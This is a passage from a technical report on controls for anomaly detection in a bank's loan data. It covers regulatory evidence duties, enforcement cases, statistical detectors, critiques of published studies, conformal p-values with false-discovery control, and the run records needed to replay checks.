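The section covers financial statements, so it affects the fields of the loan file unevenly. Balances, days past due and collateral values feed the allowance for loan losses, which appears in the accounts. Risk weights mainly affect regulatory capital. If management relies on the isolation forest to catch wrong balances, it should be able to show that:

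- the check ran on every night it was meant to run;
- it received the whole file;
- only authorised people changed its threshold;
- reviewers resolved its flags.

Management can often avoid relying on the detector. Twenty missed errors among 200,000 loans will rarely cause a material misstatement, but one systematic fault across thousands of loans could. A monthly reconciliation of total balances with the general ledger would catch many large faults and is much easier to prove effective. The bank could name the reconciliation as its main control and treat the detector as an extra. However, the totals can agree while the days-past-due field is wrong on every loan, so each important field needs a control that covers it.

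### New York's Part 504

Part 504 of the New York State Department of Financial Services' regulations comes closer than any other text here to fully specifying an auditable detector. It has been in force since 1 January 2017 and binds state-chartered banks, state-licensed branches of foreign banks, check cashers and money transmitters. It governs software that monitors transactions for money laundering and screens them against sanctions lists, so it doesn't cover the loan file.

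An institution under Part 504 must identify every source of relevant data, validate the data's integrity, accuracy and quality, and make sure that the data move completely and accurately from source to monitoring system. At Metro Bank, the nightly extract failed on exactly this last point. The institution must also:

- document its current detection scenarios, with their assumptions, parameters and thresholds;
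- test the programme from end to end, before and after it goes live, including data mapping, detection logic and model validation;
- define, manage, control, report and audit changes to the programme;
- set out how staff investigate alerts, who decides the outcome and how they document the decision;
- keep reviewing whether the scenarios and thresholds still suit its risks.

The extent of these duties depends on the institution's own risk assessment. By 15 April each year, the board or a senior officer must certify compliance, and the institution must keep the supporting records for five years. Directors who must sign the certificate have a reason to ask for the reconciliation and the change log before signing.

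Penalties in this field can be large. Federal regulators fined American Express $350 million for allegedly failing to detect and report $13 billion in potentially illicit activity over about a decade, according to Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses*.

A bank outside New York could adopt the Part 504 list for its loan file almost unchanged. It would have to add a way to measure missed data errors, because the regulation's testing is designed around suspicious transactions.

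### DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial firms. As a regulation, it binds them directly. It covers the technology a firm depends on, including the system that runs the checks, whatever they look for. Some small firms follow a simplified version.

Under DORA, firms must record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify changes to their systems in a controlled way. The technical standards also require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request or make it. Firms also need a way to reverse a failed change and a procedure for emergencies.

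It is less clear whether a new detection threshold counts as a change of this kind, because DORA mentions changes to software, hardware, systems and security parameters, but not thresholds. If a threshold determines which loans somebody looks at before a capital report goes out, a firm has only a weak argument that changing it leaves the system unchanged, even if the threshold sits in a configuration file, as in the BlackRock design. The invented bank should put threshold changes through the same process as code changes, with quicker approval for small adjustments.

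The technical standards also cover logging. A firm decides which events to log, in how much detail and how long to keep the logs, as the standards set no fixed retention period. It must protect the logs against tampering, deletion and unauthorised access, detect failures of the logging system and synchronise its clocks with a reliable source. Deleting logs after 90 days by default might suit the firm's security team, but it would leave an inspector with no logs to review for last year's capital report.

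An operations log is only part of a run record. It might show that the check started at 02:10 and finished normally, but not that the isolation forest flagged 1,080 loans or which threshold it used.

### Does the EU AI Act cover the detector?

Unlike the other laws here, the AI Act applies based on the technology used. Most of its demanding rules apply to high-risk systems. For a bank, that generally means AI intended for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as evaluating a person's creditworthiness.

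Those rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 because technical standards and national arrangements were late. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses whose rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same new date for Annex III. By that October, only one of the delayed standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared.

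The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists them as a draft in guidance that already includes the new dates. Even the final version won't be binding, but it will be the best indication of how authorities read the Act.

**When the detector stands alone**, it almost certainly isn't high-risk. The null check probably isn't an AI system, because people wrote its whole rule. The isolation forest probably is one, since it infers from data which records are unusual. But Annex III's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, and checking data quality isn't on it. According to DLA Piper (2026), even a system that calculates risk-weighted exposures for loans to individuals under a bank's internal models is typically outside the high-risk category, unless the bank also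 intends it for credit scoring. A detector that only checks the inputs to that calculation is even further from the category. The bank would still have a general duty to support its staff's understanding of AI, which the 2026 amendments softened.

**When the detector feeds a credit-scoring system**, the answer depends on what happens after it flags an application. The invented bank might also run the isolation forest on personal loan applications before a scoring model assesses them. The law firm William Fry notes that scoring models for consumer loans and mortgages are high-risk, but systems used only for pricing are not. Models that assess only companies are also outside this category.

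A bank can't avoid the rules by splitting one system into parts. In the detailed text of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), several AI systems count as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A part can stay outside if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed outputs that influence the individual case. The Act also lets providers exempt systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. Three possible set-ups show where the line might fall:

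- A tool marks duplicate applications. The Act itself gives duplicate detection as an example of a narrow procedural task, and the Commission adds that flagging incomplete forms for return could qualify too. This tool has a good case for exemption.
- The isolation forest scores each application, and staff investigate those with high scores before the credit model sees them. The European Commission says that giving input data a score or ranking is likely to go beyond a narrow procedural task. The bank could argue that the work is preparatory, but it would have to show very little effect on the assessment that follows. If a flag delays an application or leads staff to change the stated income, that will be difficult.
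- The detector replaces an implausible income with an estimate, and the credit model uses the estimate. The detector's output now feeds directly into the decision, so it very probably belongs to the high-risk system.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself change the classification. The detector also loses the exemption if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate traits such as their finances or reliability. A check for mistyped incomes evaluates records, but the bank would be profiling applicants if it used the same scores to find those who may be lying. The bank should therefore document the detector's intended purpose and prevent other teams from using the scores for anything else. Exempt systems must still be registered in the EU's database, although the 2026 amendments reduced the information required, according to the law firm Steptoe.

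If the detector becomes part of a high-risk system, the Act's requirements include automatic logs, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy tests. The system's training data must also be as complete and free of errors as possible. A bank that never runs the detector on live loan applications could still use it to clean the historical loan data that trains a credit model. The run records would then be evidence that the bank met the data requirement.

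### Three enforcement cases

Citigroup's case is the longest. In October 2020, the OCC fined Citibank $400 million for long-standing failings in risk management, data governance and internal controls, and both the OCC and the Federal Reserve ordered repairs. In July 2024, they imposed further penalties of $75 million and $60.6 million because the repairs were too slow. The Federal Reserve also criticised data quality management. The 2020 orders were still in force in October 2026. Citi hoped to submit an internal audit by the first quarter of 2027 and persuade regulators to lift them, according to a Reuters report summarised in PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026).

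This was a failure to repair known problems, so no single data-quality check would have prevented it. A register like the one the ECB describes, with a deadline and proof of repair for each issue, would have shown the board which fixes were late.

In March 2024, the OCC fined JPMorgan $250 million and the Federal Reserve fined it about $98 million for gaps in its surveillance of trading. Some trading data had never reached the bank's surveillance systems, and the OCC found that the bank had failed to properly monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 venues. In May, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, added a $200 million penalty and let the bank count its payments to other regulators toward up to half of it. JPMorgan settled all three cases.

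Much of the missing activity came from one exchange. The bank hadn't tested feeds that came directly from exchanges because it assumed they were complete. Matching a list of trading venues against incoming feeds, with a daily count of orders sent and received, would have exposed the gap, which no improvement to the surveillance models could have done. JPMorgan later told investors that its review of the missing data had found no employee misconduct and no harm to clients or the market, but the regulators still penalised the bank for the gap.

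At Citibank's London branch, the software raised alerts but staff handled some of them too slowly. The UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) fined the branch £4,732,830.58 for sanctions breaches, most of them between February and November 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) reports that late review and escalation of alerts appear to have contributed, along with some human error. OFSI accepted that the volume of new sanctions had strained the bank, and reduced the fine by 20% for disclosure and cooperation. The parties settled on 11 August 2026. A daily report of unresolved alerts by age would have shown the backlog growing. The equivalent for the loan file is the number of flags without a disposition when the capital report goes out.

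### Duties and evidence

The table shows what evidence each duty calls for in a check like the one on the loan file. The invented bank would use Rule 17a-4 and Part 504 as benchmarks unless it also has a business subject to them.

| Duty | Force | Kind of evidence | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCBS 239: inventory of validation rules | Supervisory principle | Policy versions | Dated list of checks with purposes and thresholds |
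| ECB guide: attribute-level lineage | Supervisory expectation, based on national law | Lineage | Path from each critical ledger field to the report |
| ECB guide: controls and issue register | Supervisory expectation, based on national law | Run records and review | Results against tolerances; cause, effect, deadline and proof of repair for each issue |
| ECB guide: independent validation | Supervisory expectation, based on national law | Testing | Validation reports and internal audit reviews |
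| Rule 17a-4: electronic storage | Law for broker-dealers | Run records, where the rule covers them | Unalterable copies, or an audit trail that can restore the original |
| Rule 17a-4: unusual-activity reports | Law for broker-dealers | Run records and policy versions | The report, the means to reproduce it or, failing both, its parameters |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 404 | Law for companies reporting to the SEC | Run records, review and testing | Proof that the control ran, that staff resolved its flags and that management tested it |
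| Part 504: complete transfer of data | Law for institutions regulated by New York | Lineage and run records | List of sources and a count of records sent, received and rejected |
| Part 504: thresholds, changes and alerts | Law for institutions regulated by New York | Policy versions, review and testing | Documented settings, change log, alert decisions and end-to-end test results |
| DORA: logging | Law for EU financial firms | Run records | Protected logs with synchronised times and a stated retention period |
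| DORA: change management | Law for EU financial firms | Policy versions and testing | Request, test result and independent approval for each change |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | Law, from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | Run records, review and testing | Automatic logs, oversight arrangements and accuracy tests; for a detector outside the category, a note of its intended purpose |

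## Choosing the checks and setting their thresholds

Several of the duties in the table require a bank to document its thresholds. An assurer will want to know why the bank chose each one. A good answer has to cover how the check calculates its score, how it performed in tests and how many flags the reviewers can review.

### Statistical tests on single values

The robust z-score measures how far a value lies from its own history:

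robust z-score = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here x is the new value, and the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) come from a training period. A few extreme values in the training data barely change the median or the MAD, but they could badly distort a mean and a standard deviation. The test works poorly when a value changes for good. If the balance in the earlier example rises from about 10,000 to 12,000 and stays there because the customer has borrowed more, the test will flag the loan every night until the bank updates the training data.

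The Hampel filter avoids this by comparing a value only with the days around it:

H = |x − window median| / (1.4826 × window MAD)

The window is centred on the value and extends a set number of days on either side, and the filter flags the value if H exceeds a limit. Suppose seven daily balances are 11,900, 11,950, 12,000, 13,000, 12,050, 12,100 and 12,150. Their median is 12,050 and their MAD is 100, so the fourth balance scores 950 / 148.26, or about 6.4. The filter flags the one-day jump but not the customer's new level of borrowing.

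Three of those seven days come after the jump, and a check that runs the same night doesn't have them yet. Peysakhovich and Sieradzki give this centred formula in their UBS study without explaining how the filter would score the latest day. A nightly check would have to use only past days, and it might perform differently from the centred version. They also test a rolling z-score, which compares a value with the mean and standard deviation of only the preceding days. Their fourth method, ECDF scoring, finds the share of past values at or below the new one and measures how close that share is to 0 or 1.

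Both MAD formulas also fail when a loan balance stays the same on more than half the days in the history, because the MAD is then zero and the formulas divide by it. The bank has to set a minimum MAD or test a different quantity, such as the size of each repayment. Any minimum affects what the check flags, so it belongs in the documentation with the threshold.

### How an isolation forest scores a record

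An isolation forest works in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample from the training data, typically 256 records.
2. Pick a field at random, pick a random value between that field's minimum and maximum in the sample, and split the sample there.
3. Keep splitting each part in the same way until every record is alone or the tree reaches a set depth.
4. Repeat with new samples to build many trees, often 100.
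5. Pass each new record down every tree and average the number of splits it goes through.

The usual score is 2 to the power of −(average splits / expected splits). For samples of 256 records, the expected number of splits is about 10.2. A record that goes through 10.2 splits on average scores 0.5, and one that averages 4 splits scores about 0.76. The score is not the probability that the record is wrong.

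A loan that is 120 days past due but still in the healthiest accounting stage resembles few others in the loan file, so the forest will usually isolate it in fewer splits. The UBS study doesn't show how well this works, because its forest had only two inputs for each trade, the value and its change since the previous day, whereas a forest on the loan file would compare many fields at once.

### Putting the scores on one scale

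A robust z-score of 6 and a forest score of 0.76 aren't directly comparable, so Peysakhovich and Sieradzki convert each raw score to the share of training-period scores at or below it. A converted score of 0.97 means 97% of the training scores were no higher. They then combine the methods in one of two ways, depending on the dataset.

The first way is a weighted average, which is green below 0.70, amber from 0.70 and red from 0.95. Suppose three methods have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and converted scores 0.99, 0.96 and 0.60. The average is 0.903, which is amber, although two methods are red. If three or more methods are red, the result is red whatever the average. The second way is a vote, in which either half or three-quarters of the methods must be red.

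The conversion makes the scores comparable but loses information. A score slightly above anything in the training period and a score ten times higher both become 1, so a reviewer who sees only the converted score can't tell a small oddity from a misplaced decimal point. The 0.95 limit is also low for a large file. If good loans behave as they did in training, about 5% of them will exceed it on any one method, or roughly 10,000 loans a night.

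### Results at UBS

Peysakhovich and Sieradzki used data from 129 trading days between January and June 2025. They trained the methods on the first 89 days and tested them on the last 40, in which they planted unit errors, frozen values, drift, sudden zeros, reversed signs and three kinds of shock. The shocks affected one value on one day, one trade for three days, or many trades of the same type on one day.

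The test used four datasets. Two contain credit deltas, which measure how much a trade's value changes when a credit spread moves by 0.01 percentage points. One of these uses spreads for single borrowers and the other for an index. The third dataset contains present values, and the fourth contains daily profit and loss split into components. F1 combines precision and recall in one figure, calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

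| Dataset | Planted errors | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 of best single method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Delta Single | 232 | 82% | 69% | 75% | 60% |
| Credit Delta Index | 130 | 84% | 69% | 75% | 66% |
| Present Value | 278 | 72% | 73% | 73% | 65% |
| P&L Slices | 268 | 62% | 61% | 61% | 51% |

The combined system beat the best single method on every dataset, by 8 to 15 points. No single method was the best on all of them. On present values, for example, the Hampel filter had the highest recall, at 78%, but raised 730 false flags, compared with 73 for the combined system. Averaging every available method with equal weights did much worse than a tuned selection.

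Recall depended heavily on the kind of error. Most of the statistical methods found over 85% of one-day shocks and unit errors. None of the statistical methods found any frozen values, but a simple equality rule found them all. Drift was hardest for the combined system, whose recall for it ranged from 58% on Credit Delta Single to zero on P&L Slices. Peysakhovich and Sieradzki think that finding drift in volatile data would require a model of how market movements should have changed the figures.

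### How far the UBS results can be trusted

The abstract gives an F1 range of 61% to 79%, and the conclusion gives 63% to 79%, but the counts in the results table support only 61% to 75%.

Even these lower figures are probably too high. Peysakhovich and Sieradzki chose the methods, weights and voting rules by comparing F1 on the labelled test period, and they describe no separate period for the final results. Although they state that the system never received the labels, they used the labels themselves when they chose the best-scoring configuration. A bank repeating this exercise should tune on one set of planted errors and report results on another.

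The 82% recall also depends on the size of the errors. Most of the shocks moved a value by six MADs, which is about four standard deviations for normally distributed data. According to a footnote, the researchers set this multiple "to maintain required level of detectability", so the recall figure describes errors that they made large enough to find. They also left unit errors and sudden zeros out of the P&L dataset because those errors looked the same as its natural movements, which makes errors in that dataset look easier to detect than they are.

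The perfect result on frozen values is partly due to the set-up. In practice, a feed can freeze further upstream. If one credit curve stops updating while other inputs keep moving, the trade's value still changes a little each day. The equality rule misses this because it allows a difference of only about one part in a million. The study lists a stale curve as a cause of drift, the error that the system found least often.

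The rule also biases the comparison with single methods in favor of the combined system, because only the combined system had it. Some of the 8 to 15 points must come from the rule rather than from combining scores. A fairer test would have given every method the same rule.

Precision is the figure least likely to carry over to production. In the four datasets, 4% to 5% of the test values were wrong, although the text puts the share at 1% to 3%. Real errors may be much rarer, and precision depends directly on how common they are:

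precision = recall × error rate / (recall × error rate + false-flag rate × (1 − error rate))

On Credit Delta Single, the system found 190 of 232 wrong values, a recall of 81.9%, and flagged 85 of 5,254 good ones, a false-flag rate of 1.62%. If only one value in 1,000 were wrong, 100,000 values would include 100 wrong ones, and at the same recall the system would find about 82 of them. At the same false-flag rate, it would also flag about 1,616 of the 99,900 good values. Precision would then be 82 / (82 + 1,616), or 4.8%. Reviewers would clear about 20 good values for each wrong one, compared with about one for every two wrong ones on Credit Delta Single.

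Despite these faults, the study provides good evidence that different methods find different errors and that some errors need a fixed rule. Its evidence about the precision or recall that another bank should expect is weak.

### Results at BlackRock

The detection tests by Saini and colleagues support even less. They sampled 100 fraudulent and 100 normal transactions from a public dataset of 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 are fraudulent. Fraud therefore made up half of their sample, compared with 0.17% of the original data. They concluded that their methods work even when anomalies are very rare, but a balanced sample can't show that.

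Both models were tested on very little data. A supervised model, trained on transactions labelled as fraudulent or normal, caught 10 of 11 frauds in a test set of 20 rows and wrongly flagged 1 of 9 normal transactions. The isolation forest, trained without labels, caught 1 of 16 frauds in a test set of 30 rows and raised no false flags. Neither test set has the 40 rows that an 80/20 split of 200 rows would give.

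With so few cases, the supervised model's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to nearly 100%, and the forest's anywhere up to 30%. The forest was also at a disadvantage because it finds records that are few and different, and the frauds in this sample weren't few.

A second table in the same paper appears to show that filling in missing values before detection cuts false flags to a fifth. Its figures closely match the averages from the tests just described:

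| Figures | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation table, before filling | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Isolation forest, average of both classes | 0.741 | 0.531 | 0.384 |
| Imputation table, after filling | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Supervised model, average of both classes | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.899 |

All six figures agree to two decimal places. The table also gives a false-positive rate of about 0.48 before filling, although the forest raised no false flags. The forest's results do include 0.48, but as its precision on normal transactions.

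This could be a coincidence, but an accidental reuse of the earlier results is more likely. If the results were reused, the table compares an unsupervised model with a supervised one and contains no evidence about filling in missing values. A bank shouldn't rely on the claimed fivefold reduction until Saini and colleagues publish results for the same model with and without filled-in values.

### Matching the checks to the errors

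Neither study tested loan records, so the invented bank can't copy its settings from them. It can choose each check to catch a particular error and record what that check is likely to miss.

| Error in the loan file | First check to try | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blank field or repeated loan | Fixed rule | Accepts a wrong value in a filled field |
| Loan lost on the way | Count of records sent, received and rejected | Doesn't test the contents |
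| Balance 100 times too large | Robust or rolling z-score | Needs a history for each loan |
| Frozen feed | Count of balances that changed since yesterday | Misses a freeze that affects few loans |
| Slow drift | Reconciliation with the general ledger | Finds the error late |
| Implausible combination of fields | Isolation forest | Raises many false flags |
| Same wrong risk weight on many loans | Rule that recalculates the weight from the borrower type | Fails if the borrower type is wrong too |

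The check for a frozen feed adapts the UBS rule to a file in which most balances correctly stay the same overnight. If several thousand balances normally change on a weekday, a weekday with no changes almost certainly means there is a fault.

### What a threshold costs

At four minutes each, the invented bank's 1,080 flags a night take 72 hours to review. Nine people would have to spend a full eight-hour day on them, every day, and only 7.4% of the flags would be correct.

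Suppose a higher threshold lowered the false-flag rate from 0.5% to 0.1% and recall from 80% to 60%. The check would flag about 260 loans, of which 60 would have wrong records. Precision would rise to 23% and review time would fall to about 17 hours, but 20 more wrong records would reach the capital report each night.

The lower threshold finds 20 more errors than the higher one but takes about 55 more hours of work, or nearly three hours per extra error. That might be worthwhile for a wrong risk weight on a €50 million corporate loan but clearly isn't for a small error on a personal loan. The bank could therefore use a lower threshold for large exposures than for small ones. It could also group flags with an obvious common cause, so that reviewers handle a faulty branch upload once instead of 40 times.

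All of this requires estimates of recall and the false-flag rate. Planted errors can be used to estimate recall. The false-flag rate is easier to estimate because the bank has plenty of good loans to test the detector on.

### Conformal p-values

A raw score of 0.76 doesn't tell anyone how often a good loan would score as high. Conformal p-values answer that question for any detector. The bank sets aside a calibration set, a collection of records that it knows to be correct and has not used to train the detector. It scores them all, then compares each new record with them:

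p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of calibration records. If the bank has 9,999 of them and 24 score at least as high as tonight's loan, p is 25 / 10,000, or 0.0025. A low p-value means few good loans look as unusual as this one.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) explains that if a record is good and resembles the calibration records, the chance that its p-value is 0.005 or less is at most 0.5%. This guarantee holds whatever detector produced the scores, although a poor detector will find few errors. For the loan file, flagging every loan with a p-value of 0.005 or less would produce about 1,000 false flags a night, which is the bank's present rate. However, the bank can now explain the threshold in terms that an assurer can test.

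The guarantee limits the share of good loans that are flagged, but not the share of flags that are false. As the loan file shows, 93% of the flags on a list can be false even when the false-flag rate is 0.5%.

### Controlling the share of false flags

The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged records that are in fact good. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure aims to keep it below a chosen level, such as 10%. The bank sorts the p-values of all m records from lowest to highest. It then finds the largest number k for which the k-th lowest p-value is no greater than:

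10% × k / m

and flags those k records. The cut-off adapts to the file, because the more records have very low p-values, the higher it becomes.

This procedure normally requires p-values that are independent or related in certain ways. Conformal p-values aren't independent, because they all use the same calibration set, which makes them tend to rise and fall together. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the procedure tolerates this kind of dependence, and the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out the argument.

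For 80 flags among 200,000 loans, the cut-off is 0.1 × 80 / 200,000, or 0.00004. At that cut-off, the 199,900 good loans would produce about eight false flags, or 10% of the 80. Reviewing the 80 flags would take just over five hours instead of 72.

Such a low p-value is hard to reach. The lowest possible value is 1 / (n + 1), where n is the number of calibration records, and a loan gets it only by scoring higher than all of them. To reach 0.00004, the bank needs about 25,000 clean calibration records, and even then all 80 loans would have to outscore every one of them. With 10,000 calibration records, the procedure could flag loans only if at least 200 qualified together, but the file contains only 100 wrong ones.

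*Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) studies this limit. In one example with 1,000 calibration records, 1,000 new records and a 10% false discovery rate, the procedure found every anomaly when there were ten and the detector separated them perfectly from normal records. When there were only five, average recall fell to 3%, and a better detector could not have raised it.

Even with enough calibration data, the detector still has to score wrong records above nearly all good ones. The usual summary of detector quality, AUROC, doesn't measure this. It is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal record. In Hennhöfer and Preisach's tests on public data, an isolation forest with an AUROC of 0.970 found only 4% of the anomalies in one dataset, while another detector with an AUROC of 0.867 found 34% in a different one. Recall at a very low false-flag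 rate predicted the results far better than AUROC did.

This warning applies to the UBS figures, which include an AUROC of 0.979 for Credit Delta Index, and to the invented bank, whose detector has 80% recall at a false-flag rate of 0.5%. The bank has no evidence that its detector would still find close to 80 errors at the new cut-off, which is 125 times stricter. A procedure that flags nothing also meets any limit on the false discovery rate, so the bank has to report recall alongside it.

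### What the 10% promise means

The 10% is an average over many possible files and calibration sets. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that controlling this average doesn't limit the share of false flags in any one batch. On a given night, a quarter of the flags could be false without breaking the guarantee.

A bank would probably build one calibration set and use it for months, so an unlucky choice of records would affect every night's results. To address this, Bates and colleagues offered a stricter version of the procedure that holds for most individual calibration sets. In Hennhöfer and Preisach's tests on public data with 2,000 calibration records, the ordinary procedure exceeded its 10% target for a median of 37% of calibration sets. The stricter version reduced this to 5% or less, but median recall fell from about 10%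 to below 1%.

Under the stricter version, with 90% confidence in the invented bank's particular calibration set, their formula gives a lowest possible p-value of roughly 4.6 / n, where n is the number of clean records. Reaching 0.00004 would then take about 115,000 of them, more than half the loan file.

### Errors in the calibration set

A clean set is hard to get. If one loan in 2,000 is wrong, a random set of 25,000 contains about 12 unnoticed errors. If just one of them scores above tonight's loans, the lowest p-value those loans can get doubles to 0.00008, and the procedure then needs 160 qualifying loans before it can flag any.

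*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) reports the same pattern in theory and on real datasets. Hidden errors usually make the method too cautious, so false flags stay below the target but recall falls. Deleting the highest-scoring calibration records to fix this also removes good but unusual records, which makes legitimate but unusual loans look suspicious and pushes false flags above the target.

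They recommend having people check the highest-scoring calibration records and removing only those that turn out to be wrong. At four minutes each, checking the top 50 would take the invented bank a little over three hours. This works only when wrong records tend to score high, so it won't remove loans that all have the same wrong risk weight.

### When the data drift

Conformal p-values assume exchangeability, which for the loan file means that tonight's good loans and the calibration loans are so alike that their order carries no information. Interest rates change, borrowers fall behind in a recession and the bank launches new products, so the assumption will eventually fail. The share of good loans flagged can then exceed the target.

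More calibration data from the same period won't help. A physics study, *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026), measured a false-flag rate of about 8.7% against a target of 5%, and the rate stayed there as the calibration set grew a thousandfold. A similar overshoot on the loan file would add about 740 false flags and 49 hours of review each night. Hennhöfer and Preisach also found that, under a strong artificial shift, the median false discovery rate was 2.48 times the target, or about 25% for a target of 10%.

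When data changes over time, guarantees on the false-flag rate lose the most value for strict cut-offs. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound that limits this rate to the target plus a term for the statistical distance between past and present data. If that term is 0.1 percentage points, a target of 0.5% becomes at most 0.6%, which is tolerable, but a target of 0.004% becomes at most 0.104%, or 26 times as much. The bound describes the worst case, and the real rate may be much lower.

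One fix is to give more weight to the calibration records that most resemble tonight's loans. In the physics study, this brought the false-flag rate back to 5%, but reaching the same lowest p-value took about twice as much calibration data. Martinez Gil and colleagues learn the weights continuously from recent results. Their method follows individual series over time, so it would suit a daily total, such as risk-weighted assets, better than 200,000 separate loans.

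Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that weighting can correct for a change in the mix of records, such as a growing share of mortgages, if normal mortgages look the same as before. It can't correct for a new kind of loan that is missing from the calibration set, because there are no examples of it to weight. The bank must also estimate the weights, and poor estimates weaken the guarantee again.

Weighting also invalidates the proof that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. The procedure continued to work in experiments, but *Almost Controlled* (Lim, 2026) gives cases in which the rate exceeds its target. In one, with 80 calibration records and eight new ones, a 10% target results in a false discovery rate of 11.4%.

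The excess in that case is small, and Lim also proves an upper limit on it. But the limit grows with the number of new records per calibration record. For 200,000 loans, 25,000 calibration records and weights that differ by a factor of five, it is far above 100% and therefore uninformative. Weighted conformalized selection, an alternative, keeps an exact guarantee if the weights are correct. In one of Hennhöfer and Preisach's simulations, it found 23% of the anomalies, compared with 56% when the calibration data came from the new population. Fresh calibration records are therefore better than weights when the bank can get them.

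The bank also needs a way to notice drift. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running total, called a conformal martingale, that starts at 1 and changes with each new p-value. In one version, every p-value multiplies the total by 0.5 / √p. A p-value of 0.5 shrinks the total to 71%, while a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by five. One odd loan makes little lasting difference, but a long run of low p-values drives the total up. If the bank raises an alarm at 100, the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 1%. The 1% limit holds only if the p-values remain valid as they arrive one after another. A fixed calibration set doesn't strictly guarantee this, so the bank should treat the alarm as a prompt to investigate.

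For the loan file, the bank could reasonably keep the review threshold at a p-value of 0.005 and have reviewers start with any loans that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure selects. It could then tell an assurer that it expects to flag about one good loan in 200 as long as new loans resemble the calibration set, and compare that figure with the review results each month. It shouldn't promise that 90% of the priority list will be wrong records until its own results support the claim. If the monthly figure changes, the bank should refresh the calibration set before adjusting the threshold, and any change to the threshold needs approval.

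## Recording each run so that it can be replayed

If the invented bank tells an assurer that its detector flags about one good loan in 200, the assurer may pick a night from last year and ask to see the result. The bank then needs that night's run record, which the assurer can read directly. The bank can also use the record to replay the run, repeating the checks with the stored inputs and settings to see whether they give the same result.

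### What a run record contains

| Field | What the invented bank stores | Assurer's question |
|---|---|---|
| Input snapshot and its hash | A copy of the loan file, a short fingerprint of that copy and the row count | Which data did the checks cover? |
| Reference data | Past balances for the z-scores and the calibration scores for the p-values | Which detector scored them? |
| Code and library versions | The exact release of the bank's code and of every package it uses | Which detector scored them? |
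| Detector file and its hash | The trained isolation forest | Which detector scored them? |
| Random seed | The number that started the random choices in training | Which detector scored them? |
| Policy version | The identifier of the approved settings | Which policy was in force? |
| Scores | One for each of the 200,000 loans | What did the checks flag, and what did they miss? |
| Flags | The 1,080 flagged loans and the check that flagged each one | What did the checks flag? |
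| Times and operator | Start, end, time zone, and the person or service that started the run | Can the assurer trust the record? |

Establishing who decided what to do about each flag requires the reviewers' dispositions, which should include the identifier of the run that produced the flag.

Scores for unflagged loans are worth keeping because some errors are found later. If someone finds in June that a loan's record was wrong in March, the March score will show whether the loan came close to being flagged or looked normal to the detector. At 500 bytes per loan for the fields and results together, each night's records take up 100 megabytes and five years of them about 180 gigabytes, which is cheap to store.

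The snapshot has to match what the checks read. If the pipeline fills in missing values first, as BlackRock's does, the bank needs copies from before and after that step.

The settings used in a run can also differ from those recorded in its log. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed old test logs for AI agents, in which a language model calls other software. Some logs recorded a temperature of zero, the setting that makes a model always choose its likeliest next word, although the software had never sent that setting to the provider. When the software couldn't find a decision in a model's answer, it stored a default such as "quarantine", and the logs don't distinguish these defaults from real decisions. Likewise, in the loan file, a loan that the detector failed to score must not look like a loan with a low score.

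Khatchadourian also recommends giving each execution its own identifier and keeping retries separate. Otherwise, a successful second attempt can hide a failed first one.

### What the BlackRock status file leaves out

Saini and colleagues print a sample of their status file in an appendix. It has four columns: the date of the data, the name of the check, the time of the last status update and the status. The 15 rows cover five checks on public bond-index data for three dates in December 2011, and all the checks ran on 27 September 2024. One row shows that the minimum–maximum outlier check on the data for 20 December finished at 15:03 with the status "Success - Breach Detected", where "Success" means only that the check ran.

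From that row, an assurer couldn't establish:

- which version of the bond data the check read;
- which limits it applied, since it calculates them from ten earlier observations that the file doesn't identify;
- which value fell outside the limits;
- which code and configuration were in use;
- whether the breach stopped the pipeline, because the red and yellow statuses described in the paper don't appear in the sample;
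- who, if anyone, signed the breach off.

When a check finds a breach, the system also produces a report with the data source, the column and the values affected. But for the 12 of 15 rows that show no breach, an assurer who doubts a result has only a general report of summary statistics for the run. The paper describes nothing in either report that identifies the code or the thresholds.

The checks on the latest data ran first, at 13:57, and those on the earliest data ran more than an hour later. Each check has only one row per date, so an assurer can't tell whether these runs were first attempts or reruns.

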